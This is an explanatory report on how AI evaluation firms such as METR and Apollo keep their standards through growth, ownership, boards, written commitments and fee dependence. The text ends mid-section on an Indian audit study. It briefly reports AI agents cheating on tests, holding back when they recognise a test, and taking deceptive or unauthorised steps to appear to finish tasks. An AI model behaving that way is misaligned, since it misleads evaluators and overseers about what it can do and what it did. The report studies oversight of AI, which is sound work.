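# How third-party AI evaluation firms keep their standards as they grow

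## What evaluation firms do and why growth weakens founder oversight

Third-party AI evaluation firms test advanced AI systems built by other companies, or check those companies' safety claims. The companies that build the systems, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The evaluation field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, put the number of organisations at a few dozen worldwide. Several of the better-known ones are only a few years old, and their founders still run them.

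A founder who takes on a few evaluations a year can read every report before it goes out, so the firm can apply her standards without writing them down. In 2026, donors, investors and governments all wanted more evaluations, but founders had no more time to review them.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. For example, if a developer says its new model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, an evaluator would send the model dangerous requests, try the tricks a determined user would try, and report how often the safeguards held.

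An audit checks a developer's claim against stated criteria, such as the company's published safety policy. The auditor asks for non-public evidence that the company followed them, such as test logs or the record of who approved the release, and then issues a formal conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, so an audit in this sense examines the company's conduct as much as any one model.

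Certification adds a public declaration that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The certificate is usually valid for a fixed period, and the certifier can withdraw it. A customer who trusts the certifier can rely on the certificate without reading the report behind it.

People use the words "evaluator", "auditor" and "certifier" loosely. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for example, describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. The distinction matters for quality control because the three kinds of work can go wrong in different ways. An evaluator can get a measurement wrong. An auditor can also misread a document or misjudge whether the evidence satisfies the criterion. If a certifier makes a mistake, the certificate stays in force until somebody withdraws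 it.

### One engagement, from request to published result

An engagement is one piece of evaluation or audit work for or about one developer, from acceptance to published result. Most begin when a developer offers access to an unreleased model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

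The evaluator then decides whether to take the work and on what terms, including how long the test will run, what access its staff will have and what it may publish. It also has to check the people it plans to assign for conflicts of interest.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, published an AEF-1 disclosure for one such job. AEF-1 is the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Under it, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and had only four business days in the end.

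During testing, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage caps, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The evaluator then has to interpret the results, since a high score may come from cheating rather than real ability, and a low one may mean that the model recognised the test and held back.

The firm then drafts its report, reviews it internally, and often has the developer check it for confidential material. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic let six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, work in its offices with its internal tools, and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The developer usually mentions the outcome in a system card, the document it issues with a new model,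 sometimes with little detail on how the evaluator reached it. Some evaluators post their full reports on their own sites.

In a small evaluation firm, the founder usually has to decide whether four days are enough for an evaluation, whether a result is real, how strongly to word it, and whether a redaction changes the report's meaning.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded mainly by donations. It names foundations, individuals, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

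Some research organisations charge fees for evaluation work, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. Other evaluators are commercial contractors, such as the security company Irregular, which sells specialised testing. This work can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs another commercial evaluator, EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

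Vals AI builds tests of how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, and keeps its test sets private so that developers cannot train on them. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z. Investors at that valuation expect growth, so Vals AI has less freedom than a donor-funded group to stay small.

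Governments also run evaluation institutes. The United States set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to research and test AI systems and issue guidance. Such an institute doesn't depend on fees, but it too has relied largely on developers to volunteer their models.

The last group is large professional-services firms. Anthropic chose Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and pays for the work directly. Accenture long ago grew too large for its founders to review its work personally, and it has the procedures a firm of its size needs. It also has other business with Anthropic to protect, which NPR reported includes promoting Anthropic's tools to corporate customers.

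### How quickly the firms grew

METR's growth is the easiest to trace because staff figures exist for several dates. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and founded the group alone that year within the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. METR became independent in December 2023, and TIME counted 20 employees in March 2024. In September 2026, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cited a later Business Insider count of around 35. In October 2026, CNBC (2026) put the full-time staff at fewer than 50.

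METR's funding grew much faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing consulted by CNBC. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR told donors that each of its main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. On 14 August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

That is about five times the 2024 figure, but the 2024 figure covers one year of contributions, whereas commitments are promises that donors may pay over several years. METR's annual budget may therefore have grown by much less than five times. Even so, funding has clearly grown faster than staff, which grew by a factor of less than two and a half between March 2024 and October 2026. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent, not funds. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at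 the time.

CNBC reported that Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. Krishnan wrote in August that the team had tripled in six months while the customer base doubled. If those figures are right, most of the staff that autumn had worked there for less than a year.

Demand for outside evaluation should keep rising. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 encourages developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. California has passed two laws on verification organisations and evaluators, and Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from January 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Developers have also begun to arrange for evaluators to work inside their companies. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November (Mowshowitz,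 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Growth also takes up the founder's attention. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the group as "investing heavily in hiring", and the one for March to June (2026) listed new researchers, former contractors in full-time posts and an experienced chief operating officer. Somebody has to interview these people and teach them what a good report looks like. A chief operating officer can take over some of a founder's management work, but cannot easily take over the technical reading.

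### What a founder's review supplies

Evaluation most obviously requires technical judgement. In its 2026 study of four developers' internal models, METR found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive steps, or went beyond what their users had allowed, to finish the task or appear to finish it. A junior analyst may copy down a pass mark from a spreadsheet, while an experienced reviewer is more likely to ask to see the run.

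The founder also keeps reports consistent with one another. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and again in the August edition. Anyone who reads both reviews will take a change in tone as a change in the risk. But if different people wrote the reviews to their own standards, the tone could change even when the risk hadn't. One person who has read both drafts can catch this in an afternoon.

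Growth can also make a firm less willing to refuse a client. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms, so much depends on which terms an evaluator will accept. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, similarly told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that an evaluator has to stay on their good side. A founder can turn down a four-day test and answer to her board for it, but a project manager responsible for the developer's account will find refusing much harder, whatever the firm's written policy.

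The founder also has a personal reputation at stake. People in the field know Barnes, and know that she was one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees before she left. If METR published a lenient report, it would damage her reputation but have little effect on that of the twenty-fifth hire.

The founder can still make mistakes, and nobody reviews her work. Founders also tend to come from the small circle that they later examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff and collaborators on one evaluation had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. The case for founder review rests on reasoning about incentives and skill, since firms do not publish error rates with and without it. A growing firm needs to preserve the judgement, consistency, refusals and personal stake that a founder provides, but it matters less whether one particular person supplies them.

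### A worked example of the limit

In an invented example, the founder of an evaluation firm has 1,000 hours a year to review engagements, after management, fundraising and her own research. A full review takes her 80 hours, because she reads the test plan, samples the raw runs, checks the analysis and goes through the draft line by line. She can complete 12 full reviews a year, with 40 hours left over.

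| Engagements a year | Hours that full reviews would take | Share she can review in full | Hours for each if she covers them all equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 480 | 100% | 80 |
| 12 | 960 | 100% | 80 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 40% | 33 |
| 60 | 4,800 | 20% | 17 |

With six engagements, the founder can review everything fully and have more than half her review time to spare. With 60, she can fully review only one in five. She could instead give each engagement about 17 hours, or roughly two working days, which is enough to read the draft properly but probably not enough to discover that a model cheated in the runs behind it. Reviewing all 60 fully would take 4,800 hours, or nearly five people with her judgement and her hours. The firm would then also have to keep those five consistent with one another.

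The annual average also understates the problem. An eighty-hour review takes ten working days, and SecureBio had four for its entire test of Astra. If a developer wants the result before launch on a schedule like that, the founder cannot finish a full review in time, even with no other work. Two launches in the same week would leave her less time for each.

At least one real firm, METR, has not reached 60 yet. Its list of updates shows eight published pieces of work on particular developers between March and early November 2026. Its study of four developers' internal models and its investigation of the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, bring the total to ten. That is already close to the invented founder's limit of 12, and some of the ten were big jobs. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.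 Evaluators who work inside a developer for months are even harder for a founder to oversee, because they make small judgements every day and a founder who waits for the final report will see few of them.

### Three ways to organise the work

Once the founder cannot check everything, somebody else has to, and the firm or the field must decide whom that person answers to.

Under direct control, one organisation employs the evaluators, sets their methods and approves their results. In the intermediary model, another organisation stands between the standard-setter and the people doing the work. This intermediary may be a lead auditor that hires subcontractors, a licensee that uses another organisation's method, an affiliate, or a fund that commissions evaluations. In the member-governed model, separate evaluation organisations jointly set and enforce the rules they all must follow.

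| Model | Who instructs the evaluators | Who checks the work | Who can dismiss whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Their employer | Senior staff of the same organisation | The employer can dismiss any evaluator |
| Intermediary | The intermediary, under the standard-setter's terms | The intermediary first, then the standard-setter if its contract allows | The standard-setter can drop the intermediary; the intermediary can dismiss the evaluators |
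| Member-governed | Each member firm, under common rules | Each member firm, and the other members or a body they appoint | Members can expel a firm, but cannot dismiss its staff |

The standard-setter has less control in the second row than in the first. An employer who dislikes a report can send it back and keep its writer off the next job. A standard-setter that works through an intermediary may learn of a bad report only after publication, and its main remedy is to end the whole contract. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, published by the data and testing company Scale AI in early 2025, describes an arrangement of this type. The US AI Safety Institute and Scale's research arm would develop the tests jointly, and Scale would run them. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so the government had no guarantee of seeing the scores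 from tests it had helped to write. Scale argued that without the arrangement, governments would have to build costly testing infrastructure of their own.

The AI Evaluator Forum is the closest thing to a member-governed body in AI evaluation. METR helped launch it, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, chairs it. Several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, but a common rule falls short of the full member-governed model until members can enforce it on one another.

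In practice, organisations combine these arrangements. METR directly controls the researchers it employs. It sent two employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and it belongs to the group of evaluators that set up the Forum. Its leaders can reassign an employee immediately or decline to renew a contractor's contract, but to change a Forum rule they have to persuade other evaluators, some of whom may be competing for the same work.

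## Ownership, boards and written commitments

A founder who can no longer read every report can still choose who reads them, but only while she runs the firm. In most legal forms, other people can remove her. Those people can usually also change the firm's purpose, and in some cases they can sell it to a developer whose models it tests.

### Who can replace the founder or sell the firm

The table shows the usual position under American law for the first three forms. Foundation ownership is mostly a European arrangement.

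| Legal form | Who appoints the leaders | Who can change the mission | Who can sell the firm | Who can overrule the founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | The board, which often picks its own new members too | The board | Nobody; the board can sell assets, but the money stays in charitable use | A majority of the board |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Directors and shareholders together | Directors and shareholders together | The directors, unless the founder has most of the votes |
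| Investor-owned company | Directors whom the shareholders elect | The directors, often without any formal change | Directors and shareholders together | The directors, unless the founder has most of the votes |
| Company with a foundation or association as its owner | Directors whom the owner chooses | The owner, within its own charter | The owner | The owner, through the directors |

A developer cannot buy a non-profit, because it has no shares. The board could sell the non-profit's tests and name, but the directors may not keep the proceeds, and a state attorney general can sue them if they try. The founder has at most one vote on the board, unless the bylaws (the organisation's internal rules) give her more. In practice she has more influence than her vote gives her, because she probably recruited the other directors, and most of what they know about the work comes from her.

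A public benefit corporation is a company with a public purpose written into its charter. In Delaware, where many American companies register, its directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. Only shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Removing the purpose from the charter takes a simple majority of the votes, down from two-thirds before 2020. The form makes it harder for investors to sue a director for turning down a profitable client, but it gives the public no way to force her to turn one down.

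In an ordinary investor-owned company, a founder's control depends on votes and contracts. Venture investors commonly ask for a board seat and a veto over any sale of the company, and some obtain the right to make other shareholders join a sale the investors favour. A founder with most of the votes can resist a sale for years, but she may also want to sell the company herself.

METR is a tax-exempt non-profit whose donors can deduct their gifts, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of METR's tax filing for 2024. Transluce is also a non-profit. Vals AI and Irregular are investor-backed companies. Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the $80 million funding round that Irregular announced in 2025.

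Apollo Research's legal form is less clear. Apollo started in 2023 as a project of Rethink Priorities, a charity that acted as its legal and financial host. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) does not give its current legal form, but it includes a norm of refusing "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that Apollo evaluates. A charity has no shares to offer an investor, so the wording suggests that Apollo has, or expects to have, a structure that can take investment. If so, a developer could in principle become a part-owner, and the published obstacle to this is a norm that Apollo's own managers wrote.

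### METR's changes of leadership

METR's top job has already passed from its founder to somebody else and back again.

The group was called ARC Evals while it was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its old home page described a small team led by Barnes and advised by ARC's chief executive, Paul Christiano, and by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in AI safety philanthropy. The team worked largely apart from the rest of ARC, but it was not yet a separate legal entity, so ARC's board would have had final authority over its money and its leader.

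Emma Abele joined in March 2023 as chief of staff. According to an earlier version of her METR staff profile, *Emma Abele*, she gradually took on more of the management and worked closely with Barnes on the main decisions. The group announced in September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and took the name METR when it left that December.

The accounts are consistent with that history. METR finished 2024 with net assets of $5,404,631, exactly its surplus for the year, so the new organisation must have started the year with no net assets. A related organisation also paid several employees in 2024, including $75,637 to Barnes. The summary does not name it, but ARC is the most likely candidate, and the staff probably moved to METR during the year.

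On 26 April 2024, METR announced that Abele would move from president to executive director and Barnes would become head of research. This is a sensible division for a growing evaluator because the founder keeps the technical judgement while someone else handles the hiring and the budget. METR's *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from that year, described a leadership team of a chief operating officer, a chief executive and a head of research, who would agree on the organisation's priorities together.

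The division lasted less than a year. Abele went on leave in February 2025, and her current METR profile lists her as an adviser and board member. Barnes is chief executive again and oversees the technical team, according to her METR profile, *Beth Barnes*. Chris Painter, the president, leads METR's dealings with governments and developers and works on expanding its risk assessments, according to METR's *Chris Painter*. He gave METR's written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026.

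Barnes was head of research for the whole time that someone else was chief executive. METR has survived a change of chief executive, which many small organisations fail to do, but it has not yet had to maintain the quality of its reports without Barnes.

### What the public can see of METR's board

As in other non-profits, METR's board would choose Barnes's successor. The names of two board members are public. ProPublica lists Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, as an unpaid director in 2024, and METR's profile of Abele lists her as a board member. METR's About page has headings for leadership, staff, advisers and research collaborators, but not for the board.

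An organisation that files the full tax return, Form 990, must also publicly disclose how many voting directors it has, how many of them are independent, and whether anyone outside the board can appoint them. It does not have to include its bylaws, so readers will still not learn how many votes it takes to remove the chief executive, how long a director serves, or whether a director may see or change a finding before publication.

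Probably the most important rule for an evaluator is that the board should not be able to edit its reports. Directors have other jobs and friends in the industry, and they have not seen the evidence. The board should still be able to dismiss a chief executive who keeps publishing weak reports. A firm can write both rules into its bylaws in a few lines and put them on its website.

Similar groups publish more about their boards. ARC names its three board members and two officers. One of the officers, Kyle Scott, also appears in METR's 2024 filing as secretary and treasurer, so the two organisations still shared an officer after they separated. *The Launch of AVERI* names the two other directors who hold Brundage accountable at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers, and states that no donor provides a majority of its money.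 One of the two directors, Mike McCormick, founded Halcyon Futures, which is among AVERI's funders. This is not improper, since a funder has good reason to want careful work, but naming the directors helps readers consider how freely the board could go against that funder.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

Scale AI's main business was preparing training data for developers. Its research arm also built and ran tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions it created with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. When it announced its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, Scale AI counted itself among the "independent entities" that would do the technical testing.

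In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which distributed the proceeds to its shareholders. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab but kept his seat on Scale's board. Summer Yue, the research director Scale had quoted when it announced the government agreement, also went to Meta.

Meta's shares carried no votes, and Scale insisted it was still independent. This was true in the narrow sense that Meta could not elect a director or order anyone to change a score. Nobody has publicly shown that Scale altered a result in Meta's favour. But Meta now held nearly half of Scale's shares and employed its founder, and anyone who wanted to compare Meta's models with Google's on a Scale test had to rely on Scale despite those ties. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to take its work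 elsewhere.

The AI Safety Institute had no vote on any of this. Its only possible protection was a contract clause ending the agreement, or removing Meta's models from it, if a developer bought a stake in the evaluator. A standard-setter that relies on an investor-owned evaluator should ask for such a clause at the start, while it still has bargaining power.

Meta could not make the same deal with METR, which has no shares to sell. Meta could still offer jobs to METR's leaders, and no charter can forbid them to accept.

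Developers have since taken over smaller testing businesses. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which sold tools for evaluating AI applications, without buying the company. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software looks for security flaws in AI applications. Neither company mainly published independent evaluations of the most advanced models, so these deals harm the public less than the loss of an outside evaluator would. But a customer who used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's would have the same reason to doubt the results as one who used Scale's tests.

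### Non-profit and foundation owners in older industries

Product testing and ship inspection firms faced the problem of ownership long before AI evaluation firms did, and some of the largest have a non-profit as their controlling owner.

UL, the American safety-testing organisation, began as Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 and was a non-profit for more than a century. In 2012 it moved its testing and certification work into a commercial company, now called UL Solutions. Two non-profits are separate from that company: UL Research Institutes studies safety risks, and UL Standards & Engagement publishes the standards. In April 2024 UL Standards & Engagement sold some of its shares in UL Solutions on the New York Stock Exchange, but kept control by holding shares with ten votes each.

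This separation protects the text of the standards. A sales manager at UL Solutions who wants an easier fire test cannot rewrite the standard, because another organisation publishes it. The separation also protects the company from a takeover that the non-profit opposes. But the managers of UL Solutions still decide how many hours an engineer spends on a test and how hard to push for new customers, and they now have public shareholders to satisfy. The non-profit has a financial interest too, since its wealth depends largely on how well the company does.

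A Norwegian foundation owns all of DNV, which inspects ships and certifies industrial equipment. The foundation has no owners of its own and needs a public authority's approval to change its purpose. After DNV merged with a German competitor in 2013, a private holding company held a little over a third of the combined firm until the foundation bought it out in 2017. The foundation kept its majority throughout, so it could take in a partner without risking a sale it didn't want.

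The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, owns the ship-inspection company Lloyd's Register and spends the income on safety research and education. Charity ownership did not prevent Lloyd's Register from selling its arm that certifies management systems, now called LRQA, to a Goldman Sachs fund in 2021. That arm's customers then had a certifier owned by private equity instead of a charity.

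This kind of ownership doesn't guarantee good work either. TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company that certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse, is owned by an association. Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone for years and hid it before inspections, which TÜV Rheinland announced in advance. No outside investor was pressing TÜV Rheinland for higher profits, but its inspectors still missed the fraud.

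A non-profit evaluator that wanted to earn fees could copy UL by keeping its test methods in the non-profit and doing the paid work through a company it controls. That would stop a developer from buying the company against the non-profit's wishes. The non-profit would still have to check whether the company was testing properly.

### What makes a written commitment bind successors

Ownership determines who controls a firm but doesn't stop them from lowering its standards, so firms also publish commitments about how they will work. How hard a commitment is to drop depends first on where the firm records it. The next chief executive can quickly delete one that is only on the website, but needs a board vote to change a bylaw and the other party's consent to change a contract with a client or donor.

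How well a written commitment holds also depends on how the firm words and enforces it. Suppose an evaluator, tired of rushed tests, promises "adequate time for every evaluation". Later leaders could call four days adequate. If the firm instead promises never to publish a safety conclusion after fewer than ten working days of access, anyone can see whether it kept its promise.

The firm then has to make somebody, such as the research director, responsible for counting the days and signing a form for each engagement. There will be exceptions, perhaps because a developer brings a launch forward, and that person should record the client, the date and the reason for each one. Without that record, nobody can tell how often the firm has broken its rule.

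A written commitment also needs a rule for how it can be changed. The bylaws might require a two-thirds vote of the board and 60 days' public notice, with the old wording left online beside the new. Finally, breaking the commitment should carry a penalty beyond embarrassment, which a firm under pressure from its largest client may well decide to accept. A donor could make its next payment depend on the firm having kept the commitment, or the board could cut the chief executive's bonus.

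METR and Apollo have both published policies that can be tested this way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its security measures, and the table covers mainly the section on governance and assurance. For Apollo, it covers the conflict-of-interest part of the organization's norms.

| Requirement | METR's security policy | Apollo's conflict-of-interest norms |
|---|---|---|
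| Precise wording | Partly: security tests and audits "at least annually", but access reviews are only "periodic" | Partly: no pay that depends on the outcome, but Apollo only "generally" asks for market rates |
| Named person responsible | None there; a shared security mailbox takes questions | None |
| Record of exceptions | None there | None |
| Rule for amendment | None there | None |
| Public notice | Published in February 2026, with no promise to announce changes there | Published in November 2025, with no promise to announce changes |
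| Cost for breach | None there | None |

Both policies have some precise wording, and both organisations deserve credit for publishing them, but they are weak as promises about the future. METR's reads mostly as a description of its current practices, and a new head of security could change many of them and update the page. METR published an account of two security incidents in August 2026, as a firm with a good record of exceptions would, but nothing in its governance section commits it to do the same after future incidents.

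Apollo's recusal rule takes off an engagement any individual "who is considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation, but Apollo does not say who decides whether someone has such an interest. It may well do so in its full internal policy. The published norms give only "some details" of that policy, and outsiders cannot hold Apollo to a text they have not seen.

Apollo also promises in its norms that it will never "actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior". The word "never" is plainly meant to cover future staff as well as present staff. But a successor could argue that a doubtful experiment did not count as "actively" training a model, and nobody is assigned in the norms to decide. Apollo is also working towards formal certification of its information security. A certifier could refuse or withdraw the certificate, so breaching at least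 that part of the norms would have a real consequence.

Most of this would be easy to fix. Either organisation could name a responsible official and start a log of exceptions within a week. Introducing a penalty for breaches would take longer, because a donor, client or board would have to be willing to impose it.

### The case against rigid rules

A written charter may bind a firm to a mistake. Evaluation methods change quickly, and the people who write the charter cannot know what will matter three years later.

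METR's history supports this. Under its old name, it concentrated on whether a model could copy itself to new servers and earn enough money to keep running. It also considered certifying companies that followed safety standards. It now has the broader mission of publishing evidence about what AI systems can do, the risks they create and how well the safeguards work. If Barnes had written her first programme into a charter that nobody could change, METR might have needed legal advice before it could investigate the Hugging Face breach.

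A firm can make a rule slow to change without making it permanent. UL was a non-profit for more than a century before it created its commercial company, and that company waited another twelve years before selling shares, which required a public prospectus. People can disagree about whether UL chose well, but it made the change publicly, so those who relied on its certificates could learn about it.

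A firm should protect some of its rules more strongly than others. It should be able to replace a test method as soon as its researchers find a better one, provided that it discloses the change in the report. The rules on who may own the firm, who may edit its findings, and whether it publishes results that a developer dislikes should be much harder to change, because these are the rules that clients and investors will most want to weaken.

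A firm can disclose a change to its published statements in a short footnote. METR's About page lists things that AI systems may one day be able to do, and METR explains in a footnote that it removed one item, finding and fixing new cybersecurity flaws, because AI can now do it. METR also states on that page that it does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but it does not say when it adopted this rule or whether the rule has ever been looser or stricter. A similar footnote would give readers that history.

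Rules that are slow to change are harder to follow in an emergency. If a developer reports a serious incident on a Friday and wants outside investigators by Monday, an evaluator cannot wait 60 days for permission to depart from its usual terms. Its board can approve a temporary exception by telephone. The firm then publishes the exception with the report, and it lapses when the engagement ends. The firm should apply any permanent change only to engagements that begin after the notice period. Otherwise a developer halfway through a difficult evaluation would have a strong reason to ask for an amendment.

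## Dependence on the companies being evaluated

Even an evaluator that no developer can buy needs developers' cooperation for most of its work. METR, for example, cannot test an unreleased model until its developer provides access.

### Money, access and permission to publish

A developer can withhold money simply by hiring somebody else next time, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

A developer can also withhold access to unreleased models, the written reasoning those models produce, internal documents, and the staff who understand them. Access is usually partial. A developer may offer four days instead of 20, set a lower usage cap, or share every document except the most important one, which the evaluator may never learn exists.

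Permission to publish matters because evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements before they see anything private. The developer can then block a report by refusing to clear it, or make it less useful by clearing it slowly. A warning published six weeks after launch is of little use to people who have used the model since the first day.

An evaluator can solve the money problem and still have the other two. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR labels 12 of them partnerships, and all 12 cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, which METR produced without company involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can pay to test a public version of an American model after release, like any other customer, but it can't use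 donor money to buy access before release.

### Free work and market fees

METR argues that independent funding, rather than developers' fees, lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate.

Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee. It wants evaluation to become a working industry modelled on older and larger ones, and argues that such an industry has to pay evaluators properly. Charging fees also avoids the situation where a charity tests a product for free and its donors end up subsidising one of the richest companies in the world. A firm with fee income can also hire people without waiting for a foundation's decision. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "you need a viable business model for this."

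One objection to charging the companies being evaluated is that they can stop paying. Apollo seems to accept part of this objection, because it describes fees as a temporary arrangement until the field is ready for other mechanisms.

| Question | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Refuses them | Generally asks for market value, and never lets pay depend on the result |
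| Grants or investment from developers | Has accepted no funding from AI companies | Refuses them from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them, including gifts made at an employee's direction | No specific rule among its published norms |
| Staff who own shares in a developer | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in the report | Takes anyone with a financial interest off that evaluation |

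METR's entry in the last row is the general principle from its About page. The detailed rules are in METR's separate conflict-of-interest policy.

METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. The current ban is much easier to defend. Under the old rule, METR could have drawn 40% of its budget from the staff of three developers. It would then have had trouble convincing anyone that it was independent of those developers, even if every donor hoped for harsh reports.

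Shares are a harder problem, because evaluators recruit from developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who leave an AI company often cannot sell their shares for some time. Suppose an evaluator has ten qualified researchers and three of them still hold OpenAI shares. Apollo's rule would leave seven for an OpenAI evaluation and exclude the three who know OpenAI's systems best. That is hard on a small firm, but the rule is still right for shares. A researcher's holding could be worth more than several years of her salary, and disclosing it in the report doesn't tell readers how far it affected her judgement. The three can still brief their colleagues on how the systems work, as long as they have no part in the findings. Disclosure is more reasonable for a friendship or a former job, since a strict recusal rule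 for those would leave some evaluators with almost nobody.

### How much revenue one client should supply

For an evaluator that charges, the simplest measure of its dependence on a client is the share of its total revenue that comes from that client's fees.

Suppose a firm's only income comes from four frontier developers that each pay the same amount. Each developer then supplies 25% of the firm's revenue. To reduce each share to 15%, or 60% for the four together, the firm needs to get 40% of its revenue from other sources. To reduce each share to 10%, it needs to get 60% from other sources.

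| Target share for each client | Share from all four | Share needed from elsewhere | Other income needed if each client pays $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 0% | $0 |
| 15% | 60% | 40% | $6.7 million |
| 10% | 40% | 60% | $15 million |

The last column shows how much the firm has to grow. It starts with $10 million a year from its four clients. If it keeps all four, it has to grow by two-thirds to meet the 15% target and to two and a half times its starting size to meet the 10% target.

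The 10% and 15% benchmarks come from financial auditing. Under the international ethics code for accountants, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed or similarly important client for two years running has to disclose this and consider an outside review of the audit. If the share stays above 15% for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client. EU law also uses 15%, measured over three years. Britain's Financial Reporting Council is stricter. It bars a firm from auditing a listed company that the firm expects to regularly provide more than 10% of its fee income. The limit for unlisted companies is 15%.

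Accountants wrote these limits for a profession with thousands of possible clients. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so a specialist evaluator that depends on their fees will exceed both limits however well it behaves. It could still use the international code's 15% threshold as the point where it must tell readers and bring in an outside reviewer. Other income might come from governments, insurers, donors, or companies choosing which model to buy.

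Revenue share also leaves out free goods, such as the model access that METR uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. For example, if an evaluator received $10 million in donations and used $2 million worth of one developer's models for free, that developer's revenue share would be zero. If the evaluator counted the free use at list price, the share would be $2 million out of $12 million, or about 17%, which is over the accountants' limit. elizabethbarnes named free model access among the incentives METR is "definitely not immune from". Each year, an evaluator could publish the list-price value of what it receives free from each developer, at almost no cost.

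An evaluator can depend as heavily on one donor as on one client. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, lists more than $22 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026 on its donor page, *Support us*, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch would struggle to replace that money quickly. But a foundation has no model being evaluated, so its dissatisfaction is less likely to be about a particular score.

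### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. The auditor visited the plant, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and sent the readings to the state regulator. The plant picked the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it.

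The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
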